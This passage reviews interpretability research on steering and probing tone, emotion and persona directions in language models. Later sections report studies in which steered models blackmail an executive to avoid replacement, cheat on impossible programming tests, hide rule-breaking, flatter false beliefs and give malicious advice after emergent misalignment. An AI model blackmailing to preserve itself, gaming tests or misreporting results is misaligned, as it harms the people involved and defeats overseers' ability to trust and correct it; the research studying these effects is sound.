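If the vectors are at right angles, each trait gets a push of only $\alpha/n$, and this alone accounts for some loss of expression. The total push also shrinks to $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, which explains why coherence rose with the number of traits. If we add every vector at full strength instead, the total push grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ and the text is more likely to become incoherent. Neither result proves that a model can't express two traits together.

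The vectors for joking and restraint may also partly oppose each other. The humour vector that von Rütte and colleagues found added winks and giggles, so it probably points away from restraint. In the toy model, suppose a vector from overt jokes is $J = (4,-2,0)$, where the $-2$ is effusiveness, and the restraint vector is $R = (0,3,0)$. Their sum is $(4,1,0)$, which has only a third of the restraint in $R$.

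One of the methods that Subbiah and colleagues tested removes from the second vector its component along the first, so that the two are at right angles. Here the order turns out to matter a great deal. With restraint first, the joking vector loses its effusiveness and the sum is

$$(0,3,0) + (4,0,0) = (4,3,0)$$

which is the average dry state. With joking first, the restraint vector becomes $(1.2,\,2.4,\,0)$ and the sum is

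$$(4,-2,0) + (1.2,\,2.4,\,0) = (5.2,\,0.4,\,0)$$

which is an overt joke with almost no restraint. A failed attempt to make dry humour from two vectors could therefore be a fault of the recipe. A success would be more informative, since it would show that the model needs no separate dry humour direction to write dryly.

### Irony in six languages

Of the styles in these experiments, irony is the closest to dry humour. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards irony, sarcasm, metaphor and idiom in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. For each language, they averaged the last-token activations for up to 500 examples that people had labelled as, say, ironic, and subtracted the average for an equal number of plain image captions. They then asked the model to continue a different caption, without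 mentioning style, and had another model decide whether the result was ironic. A person checked 800 of these decisions and agreed with 93.5% of them.

The study added the vector only to the prompt's tokens, so any effect on the continuation comes from changes to hidden states that exist before its first word. The study is therefore also relevant to whether tone is settled in advance.

Vectors from one language did work in others. Over 408 combinations of model, category and pair of languages, the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. But most of that came from metaphor:

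| Category | Without steering | With a vector from another language |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% |

To find out what the languages share, Liu and colleagues steered each language with the average of the other five languages' vectors. They also removed the component along that average from each language's own vector and steered with the remainder. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model, irony rose by a mean of 15.6 percentage points with a language's own vector, 20.0 with the average of the others, and 0.3 with the remainder. So the part of the vector that produced irony was almost entirely common to several languages. In the other three models, the average vector raised irony by less than 4 points, so the pattern in Qwen3-32B may not be typical.

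However, the shared part may not be irony. Liu and colleagues ran a wrong-category control in English and Chinese. Averaged over the four categories, the intended figure of speech appeared in 16.1% of continuations without steering, 25.3% with the shared vector for that category, and 22.8% with a vector averaged from the other categories. Nearly three quarters of the gain, then, doesn't depend on using the right category. Much of the vector may just separate expressive writing from captions.

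Better comparison texts might isolate irony. When the researchers replaced the captions with literal examples from the same sources as the ironic ones, the average gain for irony in Qwen3-8B rose from 2.3 to 13.5 points, in a test on a different set of sentences. The same change made the metaphor vector worse, reducing its gain from 5.8 points to −1.8. Anyone building a dry humour vector should probably compare dry replies with plain replies to the same questions, rather than with arbitrary plain text.

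In the cross-lingual tests on Qwen3-8B, the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech rose by 11.4 points, but the share that were mostly or wholly incoherent rose by 19.4 points. On English prompts, the sarcasm rate never exceeded 1%, even at a steering strength where 83% of the scored outputs were incoherent.

The irony that did appear was sometimes overt. One steered model continued a caption about a woman on the phone with an outburst about the whole office listening in, and put scare quotes around "urgent" and "forgotten". Like the humour vector, this vector seems better at adding signals that a remark is not literal than at leaving them out.

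### Steering against asking

Someone who simply wants dry replies could ask for them. Liu and colleagues measured what happens when the prompt requests the figure of speech, in two of their models. Averaged over the same 22 combinations of language and category, the results were:

| Model | Steering | Asking | Coherence with steering (0–4) | Coherence with asking (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 51% | 3.02 | 3.45 |
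| Ministral-3-8B | 26% | 87% | 2.62 | 3.61 |

Prompting did much better than steering on both measures, though the researchers don't report separate prompting results for irony. The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering because they used the same layer and strength for every category, but better tuning would have to close a large gap of 33 to 61 points.

The case for steering is mostly about control. Diallo and colleagues argue that adjusting a single number can strengthen a tone gradually, which is hard to do with words, and Subbiah and colleagues mention that models can drift from their instructions in long conversations. Neither group compared steering with a prompt that asked for the same style. The experiment with four tones does show that steering can work even when the prompt asks for a different tone. Adding a condition in which the prompt asked for the target tone would have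 been easy, and would have told us more about steering's practical value.

When a user asks for irony, the model computes hidden states for the task across many layers and tokens. If adding one fixed vector produces only a fraction of the effect of asking, that vector probably misses much of what the model does when it is ironic.

### A route the model may never use

A tone vector might produce a tone through some side effect on later layers, while the model uses quite different directions when it produces that tone without the vector. Changing the tone by adding a vector therefore doesn't show how the model normally produces it, just as pushing a car doesn't show how the engine turns the wheels.

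The best reason to take this seriously comes from Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. Instead of a fixed strength, they let the strength depend on the hidden state:

$$h' = h + (c \cdot [h, 1])\, d$$

Here $d$ is the steering direction, $[h,1]$ is the hidden state with a 1 at the end, and $c$ is a list of weights trained at each layer on only ten example prompts and answers. On several of the 11 tasks, which included ornate vocabulary and positive sentiment, steering worked even when $d$ was a random direction, although directions from probes generally did better. A random direction doesn't represent ornate vocabulary, so steering worked in that case because training had fitted $c$ to make use of the direction, with about 131,000 weights in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

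Hsu and colleagues found the same mismatch with two common fine-tuning methods, which train small additions to a model's weights or hidden states. The methods produced directions that steered well but, when used as probes, detected the relevant concept only slightly better than random directions. So if researchers can train a vector or its strength to produce a behaviour, that is poor evidence that the model represents the behaviour along that vector.

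The objection applies less to the tone vectors above, which are averages of hidden states applied at a fixed strength. Nobody trained them to produce an output, and in the four-tone experiment they outperformed random directions of the same length in 142 of 152 comparisons. Positions along the formal–casual direction also ordered human-written sentences correctly, so they vary with tone in ordinary text as well as under steering.

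But these pushes were very large. In the four-tone experiment the strength was 50 times the root mean square of the hidden state. The root mean square is the state's length divided by $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so the push was $50/64$, or 78%, of the state's length. A push of that size at right angles to the state turns it by 38 degrees. In the irony experiment the push was about as long as a typical hidden state, for which the same calculation gives 45 degrees. Ordinary text may never put the model in such states, so its behaviour there may not reflect how it normally sets its tone.

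One remedy is to insert only values within the normal range. When Tigges and colleagues swapped sentiment components between pairs of texts, they inserted only values the model had produced itself, and their difference-of-means direction rarely reversed predictions on real film reviews. Tone directions might also have less effect under that test.

The other remedy is to remove the direction while the model writes in the tone without steering, which none of the four studies of tone and style above did. Suppose a model is instructed to be dry, and it still answers the laptop question with "The rain will be fine" after researchers remove the restraint direction at every layer and token. Then the model doesn't need that direction to be dry, even if adding the direction reliably makes its answers dry.

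## Whether the tone is set before the reply begins

Erasing a tone direction throughout a reply could show that the model needs the direction to produce that tone, but not when the model sets the tone. On the "settled in advance" reading, the model sets it before writing the first word.

If the program always picks the likeliest token (greedy decoding), the prompt determines every word of the reply and therefore its tone, even if the model has no internal variable for tone. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get different replies even though the hidden states at the end of the prompt are the same each time. If the model answers the laptop question dryly in 12 tries out of 20, the difference between those 12 replies and the other 8 must have come from the random choice of tokens during the reply.

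This limits how well any probe can do before the reply starts. If $p(x)$ is the chance that prompt $x$ gets a dry reply, the best possible accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max\big(p(x),\, 1 - p(x)\big)\right]$$

Suppose half the prompts get a dry reply 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe applied before the reply begins can then predict the tone with at most 90% accuracy. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the limit is 60%. Asking the same question many times is therefore an easy first test, because the tone can only be settled in advance if nearly all the replies share it.

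### What an early probe might detect

A probe on the last hidden state before the reply might predict the tone well only because the user asked for a dry answer and the probe detects that request. To rule this out, researchers can remove every request for a tone, including any in the developer's standing instructions. They can also keep the requests and look at cases where the model fails to comply. If the probe predicts "dry" and the reply is cheerful, the probe was detecting the instruction. Kwon found a similar mismatch in some models, which did not act on an intention that a probe could read just before the reply.

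Anyone who reads the prompt can also guess the tone from its topic, since most chatbots will be gentle about a bereavement and playful about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. To control for this, researchers can test how well a classifier predicts the tone from the prompt's text alone. A bag-of-words classifier is a weak control, and a second language model that reads the prompt and predicts the tone is a stronger one. Researchers could also train a probe on the second model's hidden states. If it predicts the first model's tone as well as a probe on the first model does, the information is about the prompt and not about anything particular to the first model.

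A probe that passes these tests may have detected a tone that the model selected without anyone naming it, but the evidence would still be only correlational. Activation patching is a more direct test. It replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from another run. If one laptop question reliably gets a dry reply and another gets a plain one, we can swap the states at the end of the two prompts and see whether the tones of the replies also switch.

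### Predicting attributes of a whole reply

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of prompts to predict six attributes of the replies:

- the reply's length in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
- which of four kinds of animal the model adds to a story
- which of five answers it picks after explaining its reasoning
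- whether its answer to a difficult multiple-choice question is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement is correct

Like tone, these attributes can't be identified from the first token of the reply, though none of them is a tone. The researchers used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions, with greedy decoding throughout. Their probes were small neural networks, which can detect nonlinear patterns as well as linear ones.

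The predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values in the chat models and less strongly in the base models. The probes beat chance on the other four attributes, where chance was 25% for the animals, 20% for the chosen answers and 50% for the two kinds of correctness. They also beat chance when trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another. Within each model family, the larger models' replies were easier to predict.

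A probe can beat chance by using clues in the prompt. Anyone can guess that "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" will get a longer reply than a question about the capital of France, that a complicated problem will take more steps, or that an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. Testing on a second collection of prompts doesn't help much, because the same clues work there. To rule this out, the probes would have to beat a classifier given only the prompt's text.

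Dong and colleagues also applied their probes for story animals and answer correctness at later points in the reply. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model first represents the overall plan, then mainly the next few words, and finally the overall plan again. But they had trained these probes on states at the end of the prompt. States in the middle of a reply may contain the same information in a different form, so the dip may only mean that these probes could not detect it.

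The probing study leaves open whether the models use this information. When asked to estimate the length of their own replies, the models did far worse than the probes. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) goes further and blames models' poor record at hitting a requested word count on the lack of any internal representation of length. The paper bases its training method on this claim without first testing it, and the probe results count against the claim's strongest version. The claim and the results can be partly reconciled, though, because a state that indicates roughly how long a reply will run is not much use for stopping at exactly 100 words. Similarly, a model could have a state that predicts a dry reply and still be bad at adjusting how dry it is.

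### Predicting particular words

Probes do much worse on individual words. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families continue passages of ordinary text, and trained linear probes to predict the token that the model would produce a given number of places later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, it was no better than a unigram baseline, which uses only how common each token is. The probes had to choose among at least 128,000 tokens, many of which are very unlikely to have appeared in the 1,000 training passages, so they could have missed a weak signal. But when models continue ordinary text, they evidently don't hold a clear plan of their wording that a simple probe can read.

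Ma and Rui got a different result for rhyme. They had the models complete couplets, and trained probes on the line break to predict the last word of the second line. That word came eight tokens later on average, yet the probes predicted it far better than they had predicted words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. To measure what was special about the line break, Ma and Rui took the accuracy of the line-break probes and subtracted the accuracy of probes on the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the difference grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the other two families, it was clearly above zero only in the largest models.

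They then used activation patching, for example by running a model on a line ending in "fright" and replacing the states at the line break with those from a version ending in "fear". When they did this at every layer, Gemma-3-27B rhymed with the inserted word in 67% of its completions. None of the other 13 models did so in more than 7%, including one with 70 billion parameters. Replacing the states at the rhyme word itself worked well in most of the models. So although the rhyme can be read at the line break in several models, only Gemma-3-27B seems to use it there, while the others seem to use the states at the rhyme word. The result rests on only five pairs of couplets, but the gap between 67% and 7% is too large to be due to sampling chance.

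A model could follow an instruction to be dry in the same way, by attending to it as it generates each new word. The prompt would then largely determine the tone, even though the last state before the reply had no special role.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets out a stricter test. A model counts as planning a word if a sparse autoencoder feature that promotes the word is active well before the word appears, and if suppressing that feature changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the word, and stops the word from appearing. If the feature matters only immediately before the word, the model counts as improvising.

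Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans "rabbit" or "habit" in advance when it has to rhyme with "grab it". Given the same first line, the much smaller Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no sign of planning. Gemma did sometimes plan in programming tasks. When it wrote code to sort a list by the second item of each entry, a feature for the "1" that identifies that item affected a comma several tokens before the "1" appeared. At other points in similar tasks, it improvised.

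Dry humour has no characteristic word that a feature could promote. An equivalent test for tone would therefore need to find a feature that is active before the reply begins and show that suppressing it makes the whole reply plainer from the first words.

### How a tone could be settled before the words

It isn't contradictory for a model to settle the tone early and the words late. The probability of a tone is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that have it:

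$$P(\text{dry} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{dry replies}} P(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a prompt gets a dry reply 95% of the time, and there are 1,000 equally likely dry replies. The tone is then nearly certain, but each of those replies has a probability of less than 0.1%. Choosing randomly between "the rain will be fine" and "I'm sure the keyboard could use a rinse" changes the wording but not the tone.

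The overall tone of a reply can be predictable even if it wasn't set before the reply began. Suppose a reply has 25 sentences, each with a 60% chance of being dry regardless of the others. If we guess that most of the sentences will be dry, we will be right about 85% of the time, because the chance variations largely cancel out. A slight tendency towards dryness in each sentence can therefore look like a tone set in advance if we only examine the reply as a whole.

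### Emotion just before the reply

The closest thing to a measurement of tone at this point comes from Anthropic's study of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who feels that emotion. They told the model not to use the word or its synonyms.

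The researchers ran the stories back through the model and, for each emotion, averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onward at a layer about two thirds of the way through. They subtracted the average over all the emotions and removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues vary, to filter out differences unrelated to emotion. The results are the "emotion vectors". Their two main dimensions roughly matched people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.66.

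These vectors respond to more than vocabulary. When a user mentions taking a painkiller for back pain, changing only the number of milligrams from a safe dose to a dangerous one makes the "afraid" vector more active just before the reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model's state before a reply predicts the reply's emotion. They wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one we would expect in the answer. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. All eight end with "What do you think?", so the user never requests a tone. The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message, at the last token before the reply (a colon after the speaker's label), and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The values at the colon correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the values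 at the end of the user's message.

So the state just before the reply carries more information about the reply's emotion than the end of the user's message does. It is much less clear whether that state fixes the tone. Twenty tokens is about one sentence, such as "That's a rough situation, especially after 15 years", which is too short to show much about the tone of a long reply. The researchers also used the same vectors to measure both the prediction and the outcome. Anything other than emotion that affects those measurements, such as talk of chest pains, could affect them both at the colon and in the reply and raise the correlation. Having people rate the replies would have avoided this problem.

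Some of the 0.87 correlation may also reflect what all the replies have in common. The "loving" vector rose at the colon for all eight messages. If the researchers pooled all the emotions and messages in one calculation, a fixed profile with high "loving" and low "hostile" would produce a high correlation even if the model prepared the same tone for everybody. The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.11 between the end of the user's message and the colon. If 0.11 and 0.87 came from the same set of values, the third correlation, between the user's message and the reply, could be at most about 0.59, which is the reported figure. A correlation is unlikely to fall right at its maximum by chance, so the three correlations probably come from different selections of emotions.

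The researchers also found evidence for a fixed profile when they compared the finished model with its base version at the same colon. Further training had made vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active and "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic" less active. The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on emotionally difficult ones. Part of the emotional state before a reply therefore seems to be a default that hardly depends on the question. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that training fixes some of the Assistant's character before any conversation starts.

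The eight messages rule out an explicit request as the explanation, but not the topic. Most people could guess from the topic alone that someone who has just lost a job will get sympathy. The researchers also didn't swap the states at the colon to see whether the reply changed to match. The most relevant intervention is still the irony experiment by Liu, Zhan and colleagues, which steered only the prompt's tokens, though very strongly.

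### What the emotion vectors do to behaviour

The emotion vectors also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model act as an email assistant at a fictional company, where it finds out that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They also gave it programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass, and counted how often it cheated. The table shows one blackmail scenario and one programming task, with a push of 5% of a hidden state's typical length, compared with 78% in the experiment with four tones.

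| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Over seven programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when pushed hardest away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when pushed hardest towards it. The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, notes that the released version rarely blackmails anyone. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is good or bad. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but with stronger anger the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

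Steering also changed milder behaviour. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and steering away from them made it harsher. For example, one user claimed to paint disasters before they happened. The model normally suggested politely that this was coincidence, but when steered towards "loving" it called the paintings a "profound gift".

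The researchers wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario and collected 50 replies to each. The versions that led to more blackmail also tended to have a more active "desperate" vector at the colon, before the reply began. With only six versions this is weak evidence, and a more threatening prompt could independently raise both the vector's activity and the rate of blackmail. Still, the claim about a model "knowing what it is getting into" would need this kind of result, where a measurement before the first word predicts what follows.

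### Emotions, situations and tone

Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the vectors may represent situations instead of emotions. People in stories are usually desperate because they have run out of options, so a vector built from such stories might represent having few options left. Steering with it would work as long as the situation and the emotion occur together, but monitoring it would miss dangerous situations that people don't describe in emotional terms.

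Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. As the model attempted an impossible proof, its "desperate" vector rose, then fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented the incorrect result. Peiris finds this odd if the vectors represent emotions, but natural if they represent situations such as "presenting finished work". But people who wrongly think they have succeeded also feel satisfied, so the example doesn't favour either interpretation much.

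The programming tasks provide a better argument. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, but the model's written reasoning stayed composed. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, but the text was full of outbursts in capital letters. Peiris takes the composed cheating as a sign that desperation was not the cause. That is possible, though desperate people can also sound composed. Later in the same article, Peiris reverses the result, describing a change in manner but not in behaviour, and uses this to warn that calming a model might only change how it sounds. The actual result does not support that warning.

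Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview hid its own rule-breaking. Anthropic had reported sparse autoencoder features for concealment in those episodes, but no measurements of the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors did not change there, they would be missing something important. That still wouldn't settle what the "desperate" vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues concede that details of the stories probably affect their vectors to some extent, and their method cannot fully separate an emotion from the situations that usually cause it.

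Whichever side is right, the composed cheating shows that an emotion vector can change what a model does without visibly changing how it sounds. Emotion in this study is what a character would feel in the circumstances, while tone is the attitude the text conveys. The two often match, but in dry humour they usually don't. A character could say "The rain will be fine" while amused, irritated or bored. The 171 words include "amused", "playful" and "indifferent" but nothing like "deadpan". The closest representation in the study is of what the researchers call deflected emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. Someone telling a deadpan joke also holds back the expected reaction, but the researchers didn't test humour.

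### Whether a tone persists

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors are mostly local. They reflect the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the one about to come, rather than a lasting mood. When a user wrote excitedly to the model, the "calm" vector was inactive on the user's words but became active at the colon before the reply and in the measured reply itself. According to Anthropic, when the model writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions and may return to the Assistant's afterwards.

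The researchers also searched for a lasting state. They generated dialogues in which a character has one of 15 emotions but may hide it, discuss something neutral, write a story or talk about other people. A probe trained on all of these dialogues identified the emotion with 39% accuracy when the topic was neutral and 71% to 83% otherwise, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents the probe responded weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state may still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

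A language model doesn't need a persistent mood to stay in character. Attention lets each layer draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the model can look up the emotion again whenever it is relevant. In an ordinary language model, each hidden state depends only on the text so far, so the text determines any mood the model has. If we paste in a conversation that people wrote, the hidden states are exactly the same as if the model had written the Assistant's lines itself. We don't yet know whether the model keeps a tone active on every token or works it out again from earlier text each time.

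*Trait Vectors and Tonal Mimicry in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), an informal experiment by a blogger, suggests that the tone at least changes easily. The blogger built vectors for traits such as "cheerful" and "cynical" in Qwen3-14B by comparing its answers in character with its normal answers. Another model then played a user who became steadily more cheerful, cynical, depressed or sadistic, and the blogger measured the vectors in each message.

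With a cynical user, Qwen's replies were closest to "cheerful" at first, but after the user's third message their similarity to "cynical" rose to about the same level as the user's. Qwen doesn't simply copy the user's tone, since depressed users mostly got a caring one. The tone also shifted within some replies, which began by strongly mirroring the user and became slightly more "concerned" towards the end. If that holds up, a prediction that is right about a reply's opening tone could still be wrong about its last paragraph.

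The blogger ran only two conversations for each trait and starting topic, and most of the measurements are averages over whole messages. The experiment also can't show where the new tone comes from. By the fourth turn, both the user and the model have written cynical messages, and either's could be responsible. We could test this by keeping the user's messages and replacing the model's earlier replies with plain ones that make the same points. If a model that had been dry for five turns answered plainly after this change, it must have been taking the tone from its own earlier replies.

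## What else changes when the tone changes

If a chatbot answers the laptop question with only "The rain will be fine", its reply differs from a plain one in content as well as tone. It doesn't mention that rain can short-circuit the laptop and ruin the battery, and a user who takes it literally may lose the laptop. Saying that a model knows what it is "getting into" suggests that a tone brings such changes with it, and that something inside the model indicates them beforehand.

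These two claims need separate evidence. The first is about behaviour, for example that

$$P(\text{no warning} \mid \text{dry}) > P(\text{no warning} \mid \text{plain})$$

and we can check it by reading enough replies, without looking inside the model. The second is that the hidden states before the reply carry information about the missing warning, beyond what anyone could guess from the prompt. The first claim can be true without the second. Once the model has written "The rain will be fine", a list of precautions would spoil the joke, so the warning may disappear simply because of the words already in the reply.

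The earlier argument about inferring authors gives good reason to expect that the first claim holds for many tones. For example, if sarcastic authors give bad advice more often than plain ones, a sarcastic opening makes bad advice more likely to follow.

### Persona vectors

Much of the evidence concerns character traits rather than tones. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that needs only a trait's name and description. The method generates prompts that draw out the trait and others that draw out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's hidden states in the two kinds of reply. The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, mainly for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). Steering with each vector produced the matching behaviour.

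One experiment tested whether a trait's vector predicts that a reply will show the trait. It combined various questions with standing instructions that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it. The vector was more active before replies that showed the trait, but its activity may only have reflected how strongly the instructions asked for it.

Humour was one of four additional traits in the experiments, along with politeness, apathy and optimism. But the results in Anthropic's post are for the three main traits, so they don't show how well a humour vector predicts a humorous reply.

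Training models on maths problems with wrong answers made them more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which builds on this finding, notes that the original paper reported a strong correlation between how far training moves a model along a trait's vector and how strongly the model then shows that trait.

Overlapping vectors are one way that traits could be linked inside a model. If $u$ and $w$ are the vectors for two traits, both of length 1, and something moves the hidden state by $\alpha$ along $u$, the score for the other trait changes by

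$$(h + \alpha u) \cdot w - h \cdot w = \alpha\,(u \cdot w)$$

If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving 10 units along one also moves 3 units along the other. This overlap can come from the examples used to build the vectors. If researchers build a sarcasm vector from replies that are also rude, the vector will include rudeness even if the model represents sarcasm and rudeness separately.

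One of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to the second claim. Before any training, the researchers used persona vectors to score samples from a large collection of real chats. Training on the highest-scoring samples for a trait increased that trait more than training on random samples did, even after another model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some requests for romantic roleplay, for example, activated the sycophancy vector. So the hidden states contained information about a side effect that wasn't obvious from the text. But the side effect came from training on those chats, and the experiment doesn't show that a hidden state before a reply predicts what will accompany the reply's tone.

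### How models arrange characters

If tones come bundled with characters, it helps to know how a model's representations of different characters relate to each other. *The Assistant Axis* examines this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote five different instructions for each of 275 roles and had each model answer the same 240 questions under every instruction. They kept the replies that a judge model rated as in character and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in those replies to get a vector for each role. Then they used principal component analysis to find the main directions along which the role vectors differ. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation.

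The leading direction was very similar in all three models: the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average state in default replies minus the average over the roles.

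Repeating the mapping with 240 traits gave a leading direction that ran from "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". "Sarcastic", "irreverent" and "flippant" were among the five traits least similar to Llama's default state, and "comedian" was among the five roles least similar to Qwen's. We can't tell from this where dry humour would lie, because it combines irreverence with a calm delivery.

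Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally identified itself as a language model, but the steered version identified itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose. Steering along one direction can therefore change both a model's tone and how it describes itself, although the theatrical tone here is far from deadpan.

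The models also moved along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users were emotionally distressed or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. Requests for a particular authorial voice could also cause drift. In one of these, the user wanted something "rougher, more ironic" but also a hint of spiritualism, so we can't attribute the drift to irony.

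A separate small model given only the user's latest message could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. A probe on the state before the reply would have to beat this baseline.

The researchers also tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts later behaviour. They had Qwen play a role and answer an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The measurement comes before the behaviour, which is the right order for testing the second claim. But position accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation, and the instruction to play the role was still in the conversation, where it could influence both position and compliance. The kind of character also matters. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant,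 but the model complied more often when playing the demon.

The paper concludes that training steers models towards "a particular region of persona space" and only loosely keeps them there. In its experiments on keeping models in character, the region is

$$R = \{h : v \cdot h \ge \tau\}$$

where $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a threshold. When a hidden state scores below $\tau$, the method adds just enough of $v$ to bring it back up. The researchers chose the threshold by trying four values and comparing how well each prevented harmful replies without making the model less capable. This region has a boundary on one side and is unlimited in every other direction. It isn't a place where Assistant replies gather with empty space around them, like the ball defined earlier. A dry humour region in this weaker sense would require only a dryness direction and a cut-off.

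### Sarcasm and bad advice

The best evidence that a tone related to humour brings other behaviour with it comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. When the model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

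To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on 44 test prompts had risen most after training, steered the original GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most increased misalignment while the text stayed coherent. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, active on speech by morally questionable characters. The next three were "sarcastic advice", "sarcasm/satire" and "sarcasm in fiction". Steering away from these features made the misaligned models behave better.

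Wang and colleagues explain this by characters the model learned in the first stage of training, much as Marks and colleagues do. In their account, later training on wrong answers strengthens any character who would give them, such as a sarcastic one who recommends terrible ideas, along with that character's other habits. In ordinary chat data, the three sarcasm features were most active on instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant, which fits this account.

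But the researchers were looking for features that control misalignment, so their list excluded any feature for friendly or deadpan sarcasm that had no effect on it. The result therefore shows that some sarcasm features promote bad behaviour, but not whether sarcasm in general does.

Another of the ten features, labelled "understatement", is the closest to dry humour. It responds to fiction that plays down the importance of something, and it promotes words such as "casually", "harmless" and "ordinary". It tended to become active after training on subtly wrong advice, whereas obviously wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, tended to activate the sarcasm/satire and fiction features. Subtly wrong advice often plays down a danger, so the feature may have responded to that rather than to humour. A dry joke such as "The rain will be fine" also plays down a danger. If the feature responds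 the same way to jokes and false reassurance, it could link dry humour to bad advice, but nobody has shown that it does.

Grading poses a similar difficulty, because a deadpan comedian could recommend robbing a bank just as a misaligned model could. Wang and colleagues had their grader put satirical or absurd answers in a separate category that didn't count as misaligned. This should remove the obvious jokes, but the grader could still count a joke as malice if nothing showed that it was a joke.

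The experiment also shows that an internal measurement can give early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although tests found no misalignment. Tests did find it once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad. However, the warning is about what more bad data would do to the model, and the feature represents hostility rather than humour.

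In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four openly available models and again found features for sarcasm among those that became more active. They selected 126 features whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment, and 25 of them produced it when used for steering. These five are the closest to a tone:

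| Model | Label of the feature | Misaligned replies with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Informal expressive register | 11.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Sarcastic aside generator | 11.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sarcastic praise | 10.4% |
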